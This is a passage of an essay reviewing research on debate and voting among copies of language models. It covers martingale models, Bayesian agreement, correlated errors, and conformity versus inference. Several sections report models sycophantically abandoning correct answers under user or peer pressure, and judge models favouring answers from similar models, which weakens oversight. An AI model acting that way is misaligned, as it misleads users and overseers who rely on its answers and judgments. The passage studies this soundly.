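Choi and colleagues also built a model of debate that explains why debate might add nothing. Each copy assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five copies gives the correct one a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4. Each copy then answers correctly with probability 0.6. If c of the five answers are correct, the new probability of a correct answer is (6 + c)/15, which ranges from 40% when none are correct to 73% when all five are. On average c is 3, so the expected new probability is (6 + 3)/15, which is still 0.6.

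The general proof is just as short. Let S be the total weight and p the probability of the correct answer, so that the correct answer has weight pS. If a copy reads n answers from copies whose own probabilities average p, it expects np of them to be correct. Its expected new probability is

(pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. The proof requires each copy's belief to match the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds when identical copies all read each other, the symmetric case that Choi and colleagues mainly studied.

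In this model, debate can make the final vote slightly worse. In the example, a vote on the five copies' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, the copies are still right 60% of the time on average, but chance has moved them all in the same direction. They are more likely to be wrong together, so a vote on their revised answers is right 67.5% of the time.

### What the missing rise means

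An ideal Bayesian's belief in the correct answer rises on average as she learns, even though she cannot predict the direction of her own next change in belief. Choi and colleagues also average with the correct answer held fixed, so their proof that debate leaves the average belief in that answer unchanged does not apply to an ideal Bayesian.

For example, suppose that an event has a prior probability of 1/2 and that a test for it is right 80% of the time. The Bayesian's posterior will be 80% or 20%, which averages to 50%. If the event has happened, however, she sees the correct result 80% of the time, and the average probability she gives to the event is

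0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

In general, this average is the mean square of her posterior, divided by the prior. Aaronson's proof showed that the mean square rises whenever a message changes a listener's belief, so the probability she gives to the truth also rises on average.

In Choi and colleagues' model, the copies' beliefs can move from 60% to 73% or 40%, but the average probability of the correct answer does not rise. The movement is noise, because the copies update on each other's answers as if they were new evidence. But those answers are random draws from a belief that all the copies already hold.

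The first answers contain evidence that a better reasoner could use. Someone who had no idea which of the two answers was right, but knew that each of the five copies was independently right 60% of the time, could choose the more common answer and be right 68% of the time, the same as the vote. The copies in the model, however, only shift their weights a little towards whatever they have just heard.

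The result therefore depends on the updating rule, which counts answers and ignores arguments. A copy that found an error in another's algebra would not follow that rule. The theorem shows that exchanging answers alone gives no expected gain under symmetric conditions. It does not show how often real copies recognise a good argument.

To test the model, Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of individual copies over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. But the Qwen copies fell from 49% to 40% on a formal logic test. A single Qwen copy scored 81% on arithmetic and 87% on GSM8K, but in the first recorded round the copies averaged only 54% and 77%. This suggests that the first exchange made the copies worse at calculation, which a neutral model cannot explain. Pressure to conform may partly explain the decline.

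Choi and colleagues then tried to push the debate towards correct answers. When a program that knew the solutions stopped copies from abandoning correct answers, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody can do this in practice without already knowing the solutions, so they also tried two realistic versions. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each copy adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. Both averaged about 76% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than majority voting.

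### A model in which debate wins

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by assuming that responses carry information about how to approach the question. They suppose that each task has a correct interpretation, which they call a latent concept. An agent starts with a probability for each possible concept and updates on everyone's responses by Bayes' rule. If the responses are independent given the concept, their likelihoods multiply, as they did for the two laboratories' results.

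Suppose that an agent considers two concepts equally likely, and that three agents have responded. The one correct response contains a careful derivation that is ten times as likely under the correct concept as under the wrong one. The other two responses are wrong, but each is only twice as likely under the wrong concept. The odds in favour of the correct concept are then

10 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2.5.

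Debate could help a minority with a good argument. If agents split two to one in favour of the wrong answer, a majority vote would choose it, but an agent that weighed the arguments would favour the right one.

Hu and colleagues prove that the outcome of a debate is more likely to be correct than the initial majority vote if at least one initial response fits the correct concept better than any other concept. Later researchers call such a response a correct seed. Hu and colleagues also report that debate beat majority voting on several benchmarks in experiments where models judged answers.

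But a correct seed may not be enough. If the correct response in the example were only twice as likely under the correct concept, the odds would be 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the two wrong responses would outweigh it. Hu and colleagues state in one theorem that agents are more accurate after a round containing such a seed than after a round without one, but their stated assumptions do not seem to ensure this. A round with a seed that doubles the odds and two wrong answers that each divide them by ten leaves odds of 1 to 50. A round with no seed and three wrong answers that each divide the odds by only 1.1 leaves much better odds, about 3 to 4. The theorem seems to need a condition on how strong the seed is compared with the mistakes.

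Independence is also a demanding assumption, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. If three copies repeat one misconception that warrants odds of 2 to 1, an agent that treats them as independent will give it odds of 8 to 1. If they repeat it in the next round, the odds become 64 to 1, although there is no new evidence. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model and similarly concludes that diverse responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis, while correlated ones can entrench a shared mistake.

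Some experiments favour debate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of logic problems, found that debate consistently raised the group's accuracy, and that strong reasoning and diversity among the agents were the main factors explaining its success. The best predictors of success were the agents' initial accuracy and team size. Both also make a majority vote more accurate, so this finding does not show how much the discussion contributed.

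### A leader that asks for help when unsure

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two theories. They argue that debate among equals is neutral on average, as Choi and colleagues found, but can correct mistakes when a model contributes a useful signal, as Hu and colleagues assumed. Models should therefore debate only when it is likely to help.

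In this system, one copy of the model acts as leader and first answers alone. A program measures the leader's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer, and returns that answer if confidence is high. Otherwise, a second copy criticizes the solution as a devil's advocate, and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, a supporter offers hints, and then, if needed, another copy acts as an expert. Only the leader may give a final answer.

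Yoa and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to compare this with a vote among seven samples and a debate among three agents.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens per problem | GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| Leader and supporters | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

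The leader system saves many tokens but is only slightly more accurate than voting, scoring 87.2% to voting's 86.4%, a difference of four problems. A vote among five runs of the leader system reached 88.0% with about as many tokens as the ordinary vote. With the weaker Llama-3-8B, the leader system scored 32.9% and voting 31.8%. Debate scored 24.1%, below the 25.7% that one copy achieved alone.

The scoring program may also have misread some correct answers on MATH-500. GPT-4.1 mini got 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes difficulties, but 79.8% on a separate set containing only the hardest level of mathematics problems.

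Yoa and colleagues prove that the leader's accuracy rises by at least

P(the leader is unsure) × ρ × δ,

where ρ is the chance that a supporter provides a correct seed when the leader is unsure, and δ is how much such a seed raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure 30% of the time, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. But the proof assumes that ρ and δ are positive and that consultation does no harm when there is no seed. The formula therefore gives the size of a benefit whose existence it takes for granted.

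They also point out that a leader who listens to one supporter at a time no longer meets the symmetry condition in Choi and colleagues' theorem. Breaking that condition does not by itself improve the leader's accuracy. If every copy starts with a 60% chance of being right and updates by counting answers, each copy's expected belief stays at 60% whoever listens to whom, because every update is a weighted average of beliefs whose expected value is 60%. The leader can improve only if something outside that model helps it, such as a critique that finds a real error. Extra time to reconsider might also help, and the comparison did not include a leader that simply rechecked its own work when unsure.

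The system cannot correct confident mistakes. In tests with both models on MATH-500, answers whose least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong and received no scrutiny. Yoa and colleagues say that forcing a debate on such questions often produces an echo chamber, because the supporters share the leader's blind spots. In other cases, the leader accepts a valid criticism but cannot work out the correct solution.

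### Giving more weight to confident agents

A vote can weigh confidence without choosing a leader. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which each agent stated its confidence along with its answer. Weighting votes by confidence worked slightly better than counting them equally, but only after the researchers had adjusted the agents' stated confidence to be better calibrated.

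Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, instead measured a model's confidence as the probability with which it generated its answer after writing out its reasoning. Their system accepts a consensus only if more than two-thirds of the agents agree and those agents hold more than 80% of the group's total confidence.

Suppose five of seven agents agree, each with a confidence of 0.9. If the two dissenters are also at 0.9, the majority holds 4.5/6.3, or 71%, of the total confidence, and the discussion continues. If the dissenters are at 0.4, the majority holds 4.5/5.3, or 85%, and the discussion ends. When there is only partial agreement, the program chooses which others each agent consults, based on their confidence and whether their views conflict. When there is no consensus, the most confident agents in each camp become leaders.

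Deng and colleagues report that seven agents debating for up to three rounds were more accurate than the best earlier method, by 2.23% on challenging mathematics tasks and 3.95% on challenging exam questions. Their theory explains when agents will reach a stable consensus, but not whether that consensus is right. It assumes that agents move towards the average of the views they hear, as in DeGroot's model. An agent's confidence, measured after it has reasoned, may show only that its answer follows from its reasoning, so an agent that reasons fluently from a false premise could receive full weight.

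Taking confidence into account can improve a vote without any discussion. Sakai and colleagues took 128 independent samples per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. A group kept most of its vote if its samples mostly agreed, but if they were divided, it passed much of its vote to groups whose written reasoning resembled its own. This method answered 42.2% of about 12,000 exam questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. Any method of choosing among the groups' answers could have scored at most 44.7%, the share of questions on which at least one group had chosen the correct answer.

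## Copies of one model as reasoners with a common prior

A vote among samples from one model treats them as separate opinions, although the same weights (the numbers set by training) produced them all. This shared origin looks like an advantage for applying the agreement theorems, which assume a common prior. Economists and philosophers dispute whether two people could ever have the same prior, but two copies of a language model have identical weights by definition.

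### What identical weights provide

Two copies of one model come closer to sharing an exact prior than any other known pair of reasoners. A model's weights and its context (all the text in front of it) together determine the probability of every possible answer. Copies have the same weights, so they follow the same rule for turning information into answers, just as two agents with a common prior would hold the same posterior if they had observed the same things.

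Copies fit Cave and Bacharach's assumption of like-mindedness even better, since it requires only that one rule assign a choice to every body of information. But their result also needs a version of the sure-thing principle, which a model can violate. For example, a model might become more confident in a project after reading any report on it, like the agent who was too attached to her project. A copy that had read a report and a copy that had not could then disagree, and have common knowledge that they disagree, despite their identical weights.

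The shared rule must therefore be one that conditioning on a single prior could produce.

### Whether a model's probabilities come from one prior

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for sets of answers that would guarantee a bettor a profit. For example, a model might give probabilities of 60% and 50% to two outcomes when exactly one of them must happen. A bettor who sold it a bet paying $1 on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents, would collect $1.10 and pay out $1.

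When the models answered each question in a separate chat, nearly every combination of model and probability axiom failed in more than half of the scenarios. When they answered all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30.

The separate chats are the relevant test for copies, because each chat is in effect another copy. Within one chat, a model can use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Copies in different chats can't see each other's answers, so a bettor could profit from two of them even if each was consistent on its own. Some of this inconsistency may be sampling noise, since a model that gives 60% in one chat may give 55% in the next. Averaging over many chats would remove the noise but not any other inconsistency. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) looks for a hidden prior in another way. It tests whether a model's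 probabilities form a martingale, as a Bayesian's would, while the model generates a series of answers to one question.

Besides having a coherent prior, a model must update it correctly. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how far evidence moved a model's odds with how far the model's own likelihoods implied it should. They tested models with up to about 14 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but every model updated too little on average. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model they tested, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by about three.

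Newer models do much better if they can reason in writing before they answer. In one of Filbry and colleagues' tests, models had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results, given a prior over eight classes of protein and the distributions that governed the results. Without written reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from correct after a few experiments, but newer models came close to the exact answer when they could reason in writing. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once it could run code.

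These models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior that someone gives them, but this does not show that their own opinions come from a prior. Still, copies that all receive the same written prior and reason from it correctly have a common prior for that problem, whatever their other opinions.

### Inferring what another copy has seen

The listener in an announcement dialogue has to work out which observations would have led the speaker to state the number it announced. Copies of one model have an unusual advantage in doing this, because a program can run the same model on each observation the speaker might have made and check whether it outputs that number.

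Suppose that copy 1 has read either report A or report B, each equally likely, and announces 70%. In tests, the model outputs 70% in 60 of 100 runs with report A and 20 of 100 with report B. The odds are then three to one that copy 1 read report A. Sampling leaves copy 2 uncertain which report it was, but copy 2 can still weigh the two reports by these odds.

The method requires a list of the reports copy 1 might have read and many runs for each. Without these runs, copy 2 would have to predict how it would react to a text it is not reading. That skill is different from updating on evidence, and neither Imran and colleagues' test nor the protein test measures it, because both give the model the evidence directly. If the copies can exchange text, quoting the report is easier.

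### Knowing that the other is a copy

Lederman's Evens and Odds had the same prior in the true state but could still disagree, because it was not common knowledge that they had the same prior. Copies of one model may also share a prior without this being common knowledge, since a model in a debate sees only the other participants' text, which may not reveal what wrote it.

Models can respond to this information when they have it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents typically defected, but when given a score for how similarly the two of them behaved, they began to cooperate as the score rose. The experiment tested choices rather than beliefs, so it does not show that a model would draw the right inferences from a copy's opinion.

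Identical weights are only part of what makes two reasoners alike. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asks models whether an identical deployment is them, and counts a deployment as identical only if the parameters, context, objective and preferences all match. Copies in a debate often have different instructions, such as to act as a sceptic or an advocate. An instruction that changes a copy's answer without telling it anything about the world works like a different prior. If the copies know that a program assigned the roles arbitrarily, Hanson's argument about the origins of priors gives them a reason to set the roles aside when they judge the question, though doing so might mean disobeying their instructions.

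### Copies with different contexts

Copies that have read different documents have private information, so the agreement theorems apply nontrivially to them. Combining two agents' odds requires dividing their product by the prior odds, which is easier with copies because a third copy that has read neither document can give the prior odds. People can rarely say what they would have believed without their evidence.

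Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 80% with no documents and 90% with either one of two documents. The odds are then 4 to 1 with no documents and 9 to 1 with either document, so the pooled odds are 9 × 9/4, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. This calculation assumes that the model updates correctly and that the documents are independent given whether the claim is true.

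Dialogue cannot correct an initial opinion that every copy shares. Suppose the training data justified an initial probability of only 50%. Each document multiplies the odds by 9/4, so the two together support odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%. Both copies are then overconfident for the same reason, and neither can discover this from the other's announcements.

### Copies with the same context

Copies with the same context have no private information. Their answers differ only because of sampling and limited computation, and limited computation also causes disagreement among Hanson's Bayesian wannabes. Their consensus adds no evidence about the world beyond what the context and the weights already contained. An observer can learn from it which answer the model tends to give, and how useful that is depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed across questions.

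For example, a model might answer questions with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart in advance. Across all the questions, a single sample is right 60% of the time.

A majority of five is right 99.1% of the time on the first kind of question and 16.3% on the second, an average of about 58%. With a very large number of copies, the majority is almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second, so its average is close to 50%. Adding copies makes the vote less accurate here, whereas adding independent voters who are each right 60% of the time on every question would make it more accurate.

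The size of the majority is informative, however. The table compares five copies with five such independent voters.

| Split | How often, copies | Majority right, copies | How often, independent voters | Majority right, independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 38% | 78% | 9% | 88% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 50% | 34% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 39% | 58% | 60% |

The copies are all right with probability (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵)/2 = 0.296 and all wrong with probability (0.1⁵ + 0.7⁵)/2 = 0.084. When they are unanimous, they are right 0.296/(0.296 + 0.084) = 78% of the time, whereas someone who mistook them for independent voters would expect 88%. The error is larger for narrow majorities. When the copies split three to two, the minority is right more often than the majority, because close splits usually occur on questions of the second kind.

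Unanimity helps in this example because the model is less consistent when it is wrong. If its samples were right with probability 0.1 on the second kind of question, the model would be equally consistent on both kinds of question, and a unanimous answer would be right only 50% of the time, no matter how many copies gave it.

### How much error copies share

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared error directly with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 openly available models and measured each answer's error in powers of ten. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the copy's deviation from that average.

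For the median model, the part shared by all copies made up 90.6% of the variance in error. Averaging the answers of thirty copies gave an error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's. If the copies' errors had been independent, with no lean in either direction on any question, averaging would have lowered the error by 74% to 79%.

A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that N correlated ones are worth:

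N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. For copies ρ was 0.906, so thirty of them were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. For estimates from different models ρ was 0.591, so thirty were worth about 1.7.

Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for the model's average error on a question, the copies' deviations from that average were still almost independent of each other. But Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee of accurate consensus requires independence given the true answer. Copies lack this, because someone who knows the true answer can still use one copy's mistake to predict what mistake the next will probably make.

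Three rounds of debate among five copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but changed the variance of their shared error by less than 1%. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved about as much as the debating copies, but their answers spread further apart. Reading each other's answers therefore produced the agreement, while the small improvement seems to have come from trying the question again. A program bug showed some debating copies the wrong figures, but excluding the affected teams did not change this result. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

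Averaging the answers of a model's copies reduced error more when those answers varied more. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging the answers of thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b reduced the model's error by 22%.

### Shared errors between different models

Different models also share many mistakes, which limits the independence gained by using them instead of copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

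Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some models with different names may be near-copies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

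Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the two-answer example above, two copies give the same answer 82% of the time on the first kind of question and 58% on the second, an average of 70%. Two independent models with accuracy 0.6 would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The measure is therefore (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

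Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into groups of similar accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A judge that relies on its own opinion will mark answers correct when they agree with it, even if they are wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

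Two studies from 2026 found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Hidden Clones*, the errors of 17 models that interpret images had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

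*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Even ideal forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Surprising outcomes affect human forecasters too, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

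A model's family doesn't reliably predict which other models will make different errors. In a small fact-checking test, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A mixed group can also be worse than its best member. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model alone.

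### How much weight a consensus of copies deserves

In *TRACE*, a proposal for recording the evidence and arguments behind an AI system's decisions, Chang and Chang (2026) argue that consensus between language models is weak evidence that a claim is true. They combine Aumann's theorem with Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result in one proposition, and point out that the agents it describes converge whether or not the claim is true. They call applying the proposition to debate "a modeling assumption, not a theorem", because models built from one base only approximate a common prior.

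Their argument about evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Convergence on a claim supports it only to the extent that reasoners are more likely to converge on it when it is true than when it is false. If debates end in acceptance of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Chang and Chang would therefore give consensus little weight unless the debate has brought in new evidence, an outside judge reaches the same verdict, and the result survives changes that should not matter, such as a different speaking order.

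The proposers have not yet tested these checks, and some good dialogues would fail them. In Polemarchakis's grid, perfect Bayesians agreed on 1 if agent 1 spoke first and on 1/2 if agent 2 did. Changing the speaking order would rightly reveal that 1/2 left out some of their information, but it would also cast doubt on 1, the correct answer. Requiring new evidence works poorly in mathematics, where a copy may change its answer because another copy has pointed out an algebra mistake.

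Chang and Chang also propose reporting a panel's effective size, using the same formula as Fortuna and Bertalanič. They say that for copies of one model the correlation approaches 1, so the panel approaches a single agent. The Fermi results support this, but the correlation depends on the task. In the two-answer example it is only 0.375, which makes five copies equivalent to two independent voters. Even this overstates how well the copies vote, because their majority is right only 58% of the time, while independent voters with accuracy 0.6 are right at least 60% of the time in a panel of any size. The formula describes the squared error of an average, and Chang and Chang acknowledge that applying it to majorities is an approximation.

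Copies are useful because agreement among them removes sampling noise. On questions that a model gets right 90% of the time, a majority of five copies is right 99% of the time. In Sakai and colleagues' exam questions, a single group of samples was right 35.4% of the time on average, and a majority vote among the groups was right about five percentage points more often. The quarter of groups whose samples agreed most were right about 59% of the time. When the researchers asked the model how likely its answers were to be true, the quarter it rated highest were right only 32% of the time, less than the average group. But on one engineering question, the groups that chose the wrong answer were more consistent than those that chose the right one.

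This evidence comes from copies that had not read each other's answers, and debate can eliminate it. If five copies in the two-answer example always adopt their initial majority's answer, every debate ends in unanimity, and the unanimous answer is right 58% of the time. Before the debate, the copies were unanimous on 38% of questions, and their unanimous answer was right 78% of the time. A program can keep this evidence by recording each copy's answer before the debate starts.

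## Why debating models change their answers

Models that disagree before a debate and agree after it may have learned something from each other or merely gone along with the others. The agents in the agreement theorems change their beliefs only by learning, because they respond to a statement only to the extent that it is evidence of what the speaker has observed.

Suppose an engineer says a bridge is unsafe. If she would say this of 80% of unsafe bridges and 20% of safe ones, her statement multiplies the odds of danger by four. If she would say it of 80% of safe bridges too, the odds don't change, and a Bayesian ignores her statement however sure she sounds. A listener who changes his mind anyway is conforming, which means adopting a view because others hold it rather than because their holding it is evidence for it.

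Experimenters can separate the two by keeping a statement fixed and varying the basis for it. They also need to know what the model would have done if nobody had said anything.

### Changes with nobody to follow

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions. It changed its answer 37% of the time when shown nothing from the others, 47% when shown their answers, and 51% when also shown their reasoning. Of the copies that changed when shown the others' answers, 55% also changed when shown nothing.

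To isolate the influence of other copies' answers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which a copy kept its answer when alone. In 29% of them, the copy switched to another copy's answer once it saw the answers. Some of these switches may be noise, since a copy that keeps its answer once might not keep it the next time. Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers without seeing any others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

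Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran a similar test in which seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct. The table shows how often all seven gave the same verdict on a common set of 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before their verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| The program only, first verdict | 43% |
| A request to take a second careful look | 84% |
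| Random verdicts, presented as other judges' | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
| The real verdicts and the reasoning | 94% |

Most of the convergence did not depend on contact between the judges. Seeing each other's real verdicts increased convergence by about six percentage points over a second look alone, and seeing the reasoning as well added about four more.

Shu also reports that 96% of changes in the real debate went towards the majority, but this need not mean the judges were conforming. A second look alone nearly doubled the rate of unanimity, so most changes made that way must have gone towards the majority too. When the judges saw random verdicts, 89.5% of changes followed the displayed majority. But each random verdict was "correct" with probability 0.82, so about 99% of displayed majorities, excluding ties, were for "correct", and the judges may simply have tended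 to change towards that verdict.

The comparison between conditions is better evidence of influence. Random verdicts produced less unanimity than no verdicts, so the judges gave some weight to statements that carried no information about the program. One judge that had found a real bug changed its verdict, citing the number of reviewers who disagreed rather than anything in the code.

Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's response was unreadable. The judges had initially disagreed on a disproportionate number of these programs, so the results describe fairly easy cases.

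### Corrections and new mistakes

A model that follows good evidence should move from wrong to right more readily than from right to wrong. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, some copies kept their answer when alone but switched to another copy's answer after seeing it. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

These counts understate how readily copies accepted corrections, because about half of the copies that started out wrong had no correct answer to adopt. Of the 920 that had one, 38% adopted it, while 20% of the 1,466 copies that started out right adopted a wrong answer. After adjusting for how many others shared a copy's first answer, Hao and colleagues estimated the rates at 33% for adopting a correct answer and 24% for adopting a wrong one.

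This gap favours inference as the explanation, but imitation could also produce it. Opponents who are right all give the same answer, while those who are wrong may split between several, so a model that copies the largest group would tend to move towards the correct answer.

A copy's accuracy clearly depended on how many of the other copies were right. Hao and colleagues showed a copy the answers of four others, using the answer key to control how many were right. The copy was right 6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. A Bayesian would also consider how many others held an opinion, but would give less weight to copies' opinions, because copies share many of their errors.

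Reading the reasoning behind other answers corrected mistakes no more often than it caused them in the 487 cases where only the reasoning changed a copy's answer. In these cases, the copy had kept its answer both when it reconsidered it alone and when it saw the other answers without reasoning. After reading the reasoning, 146 switched from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

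Weak partners can lower a team's accuracy for the same reason. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading flawed reasoning. On the exam set MMLU, debate lowered the accuracy of a team of two Llama-3.1-8B models and one weaker Mistral-7B from 52% to 44%. A team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models improved from 65% to 68%. Each model was instructed to use the others' reasoning as advice and was not told which model was stronger, so it could discount a weak partner only by finding the error in that partner's argument. This can be hard for a small model. *SLMJury* (2026) found that when three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases.

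### One wrong answer in different words

Hao and colleagues next varied the text around a fixed wrong answer. A single peer gave the answer alone or with an assertion that it was correct, general remarks that did not help solve the problem, or a plausible but false argument about the question. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer in the same 500 cases.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
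|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General remarks | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Plausible false argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The rates are high partly because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between rows are more informative. All three models changed their answers most often in response to the false argument. This is compatible with inference, since a listener who can't find the flaw in an argument has some reason to believe it.

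General remarks contain no real argument for an answer, yet they made GPT-4o yield more often than the bare assertion did. DeepSeek yielded less often to general remarks than to the bare assertion, which is closer to what a Bayesian would do, because a speaker with a real argument would probably have given it. The messages also differed in length, which may explain part of the effect.

The speaker's apparent confidence or standing can vary in the same way. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes a design in which a user presents the same wrong answer as a belief, a certainty, their own expert opinion or the consensus of colleagues. Unlike emotional pressure, which is not evidence, a claim of expertise is weak evidence, since experts are right more often than other people.

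Models differ in which kind of pressure most often makes them change their answers. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a GPT model yielded most to claims of authority, at rates of 39% and 48% on two question sets, about double its rate for any other kind of pressure. A Llama model yielded most to emotional pressure, at 60% and 76%. Repeating the challenge was the least effective tactic against all three models tested, which is appropriate because repetition adds no evidence.

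### When giving way is reasonable

An uncertain listener should change her answer more easily than a confident one. Suppose someone suggests an alternative, and the suggestion is four times as likely if the listener is wrong as if she is right. Her odds of being right should then be divided by four. A listener who was 99% sure goes from odds of 99:1 to about 25:1, or 96%, and should keep her answer. One who was 60% sure goes from 1.5:1 to 0.375:1, or 27%, and should drop hers.

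In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave this way when a user pushes back. They asked each of seven models the same question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then let the model choose among four options, suggested a fifth, wrong option, and asked whether it would switch.

On economics questions, the models switched answers an average of 10% of the time when certain and 38% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis, the averages were 29% and 40%. GPT-5.4 switched 14% of the time when certain and 30% when uncertain on business questions, but its rates on diagnosis were almost the same, at 17% and 18%.

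When a model switches away from an answer it was certain of, Guo and colleagues attribute the switch to sycophancy, a learned tendency to please the user. They argue that earlier studies overstated sycophancy by counting every switch. Even the lower figures may overstate it, because a model can be consistently wrong, and some of these switches may be corrections.

But an uncertain model may still move too far. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used simulated scenarios and concluded that models combined evidence rationally when uncertainty was low but relied too heavily on other people's opinions when it was high. Guo and colleagues' test cannot settle this, because a model that yields for good reasons should yield more often to correct suggestions than to wrong ones, and every suggestion in the test was wrong.

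### More consensus, less of it correct

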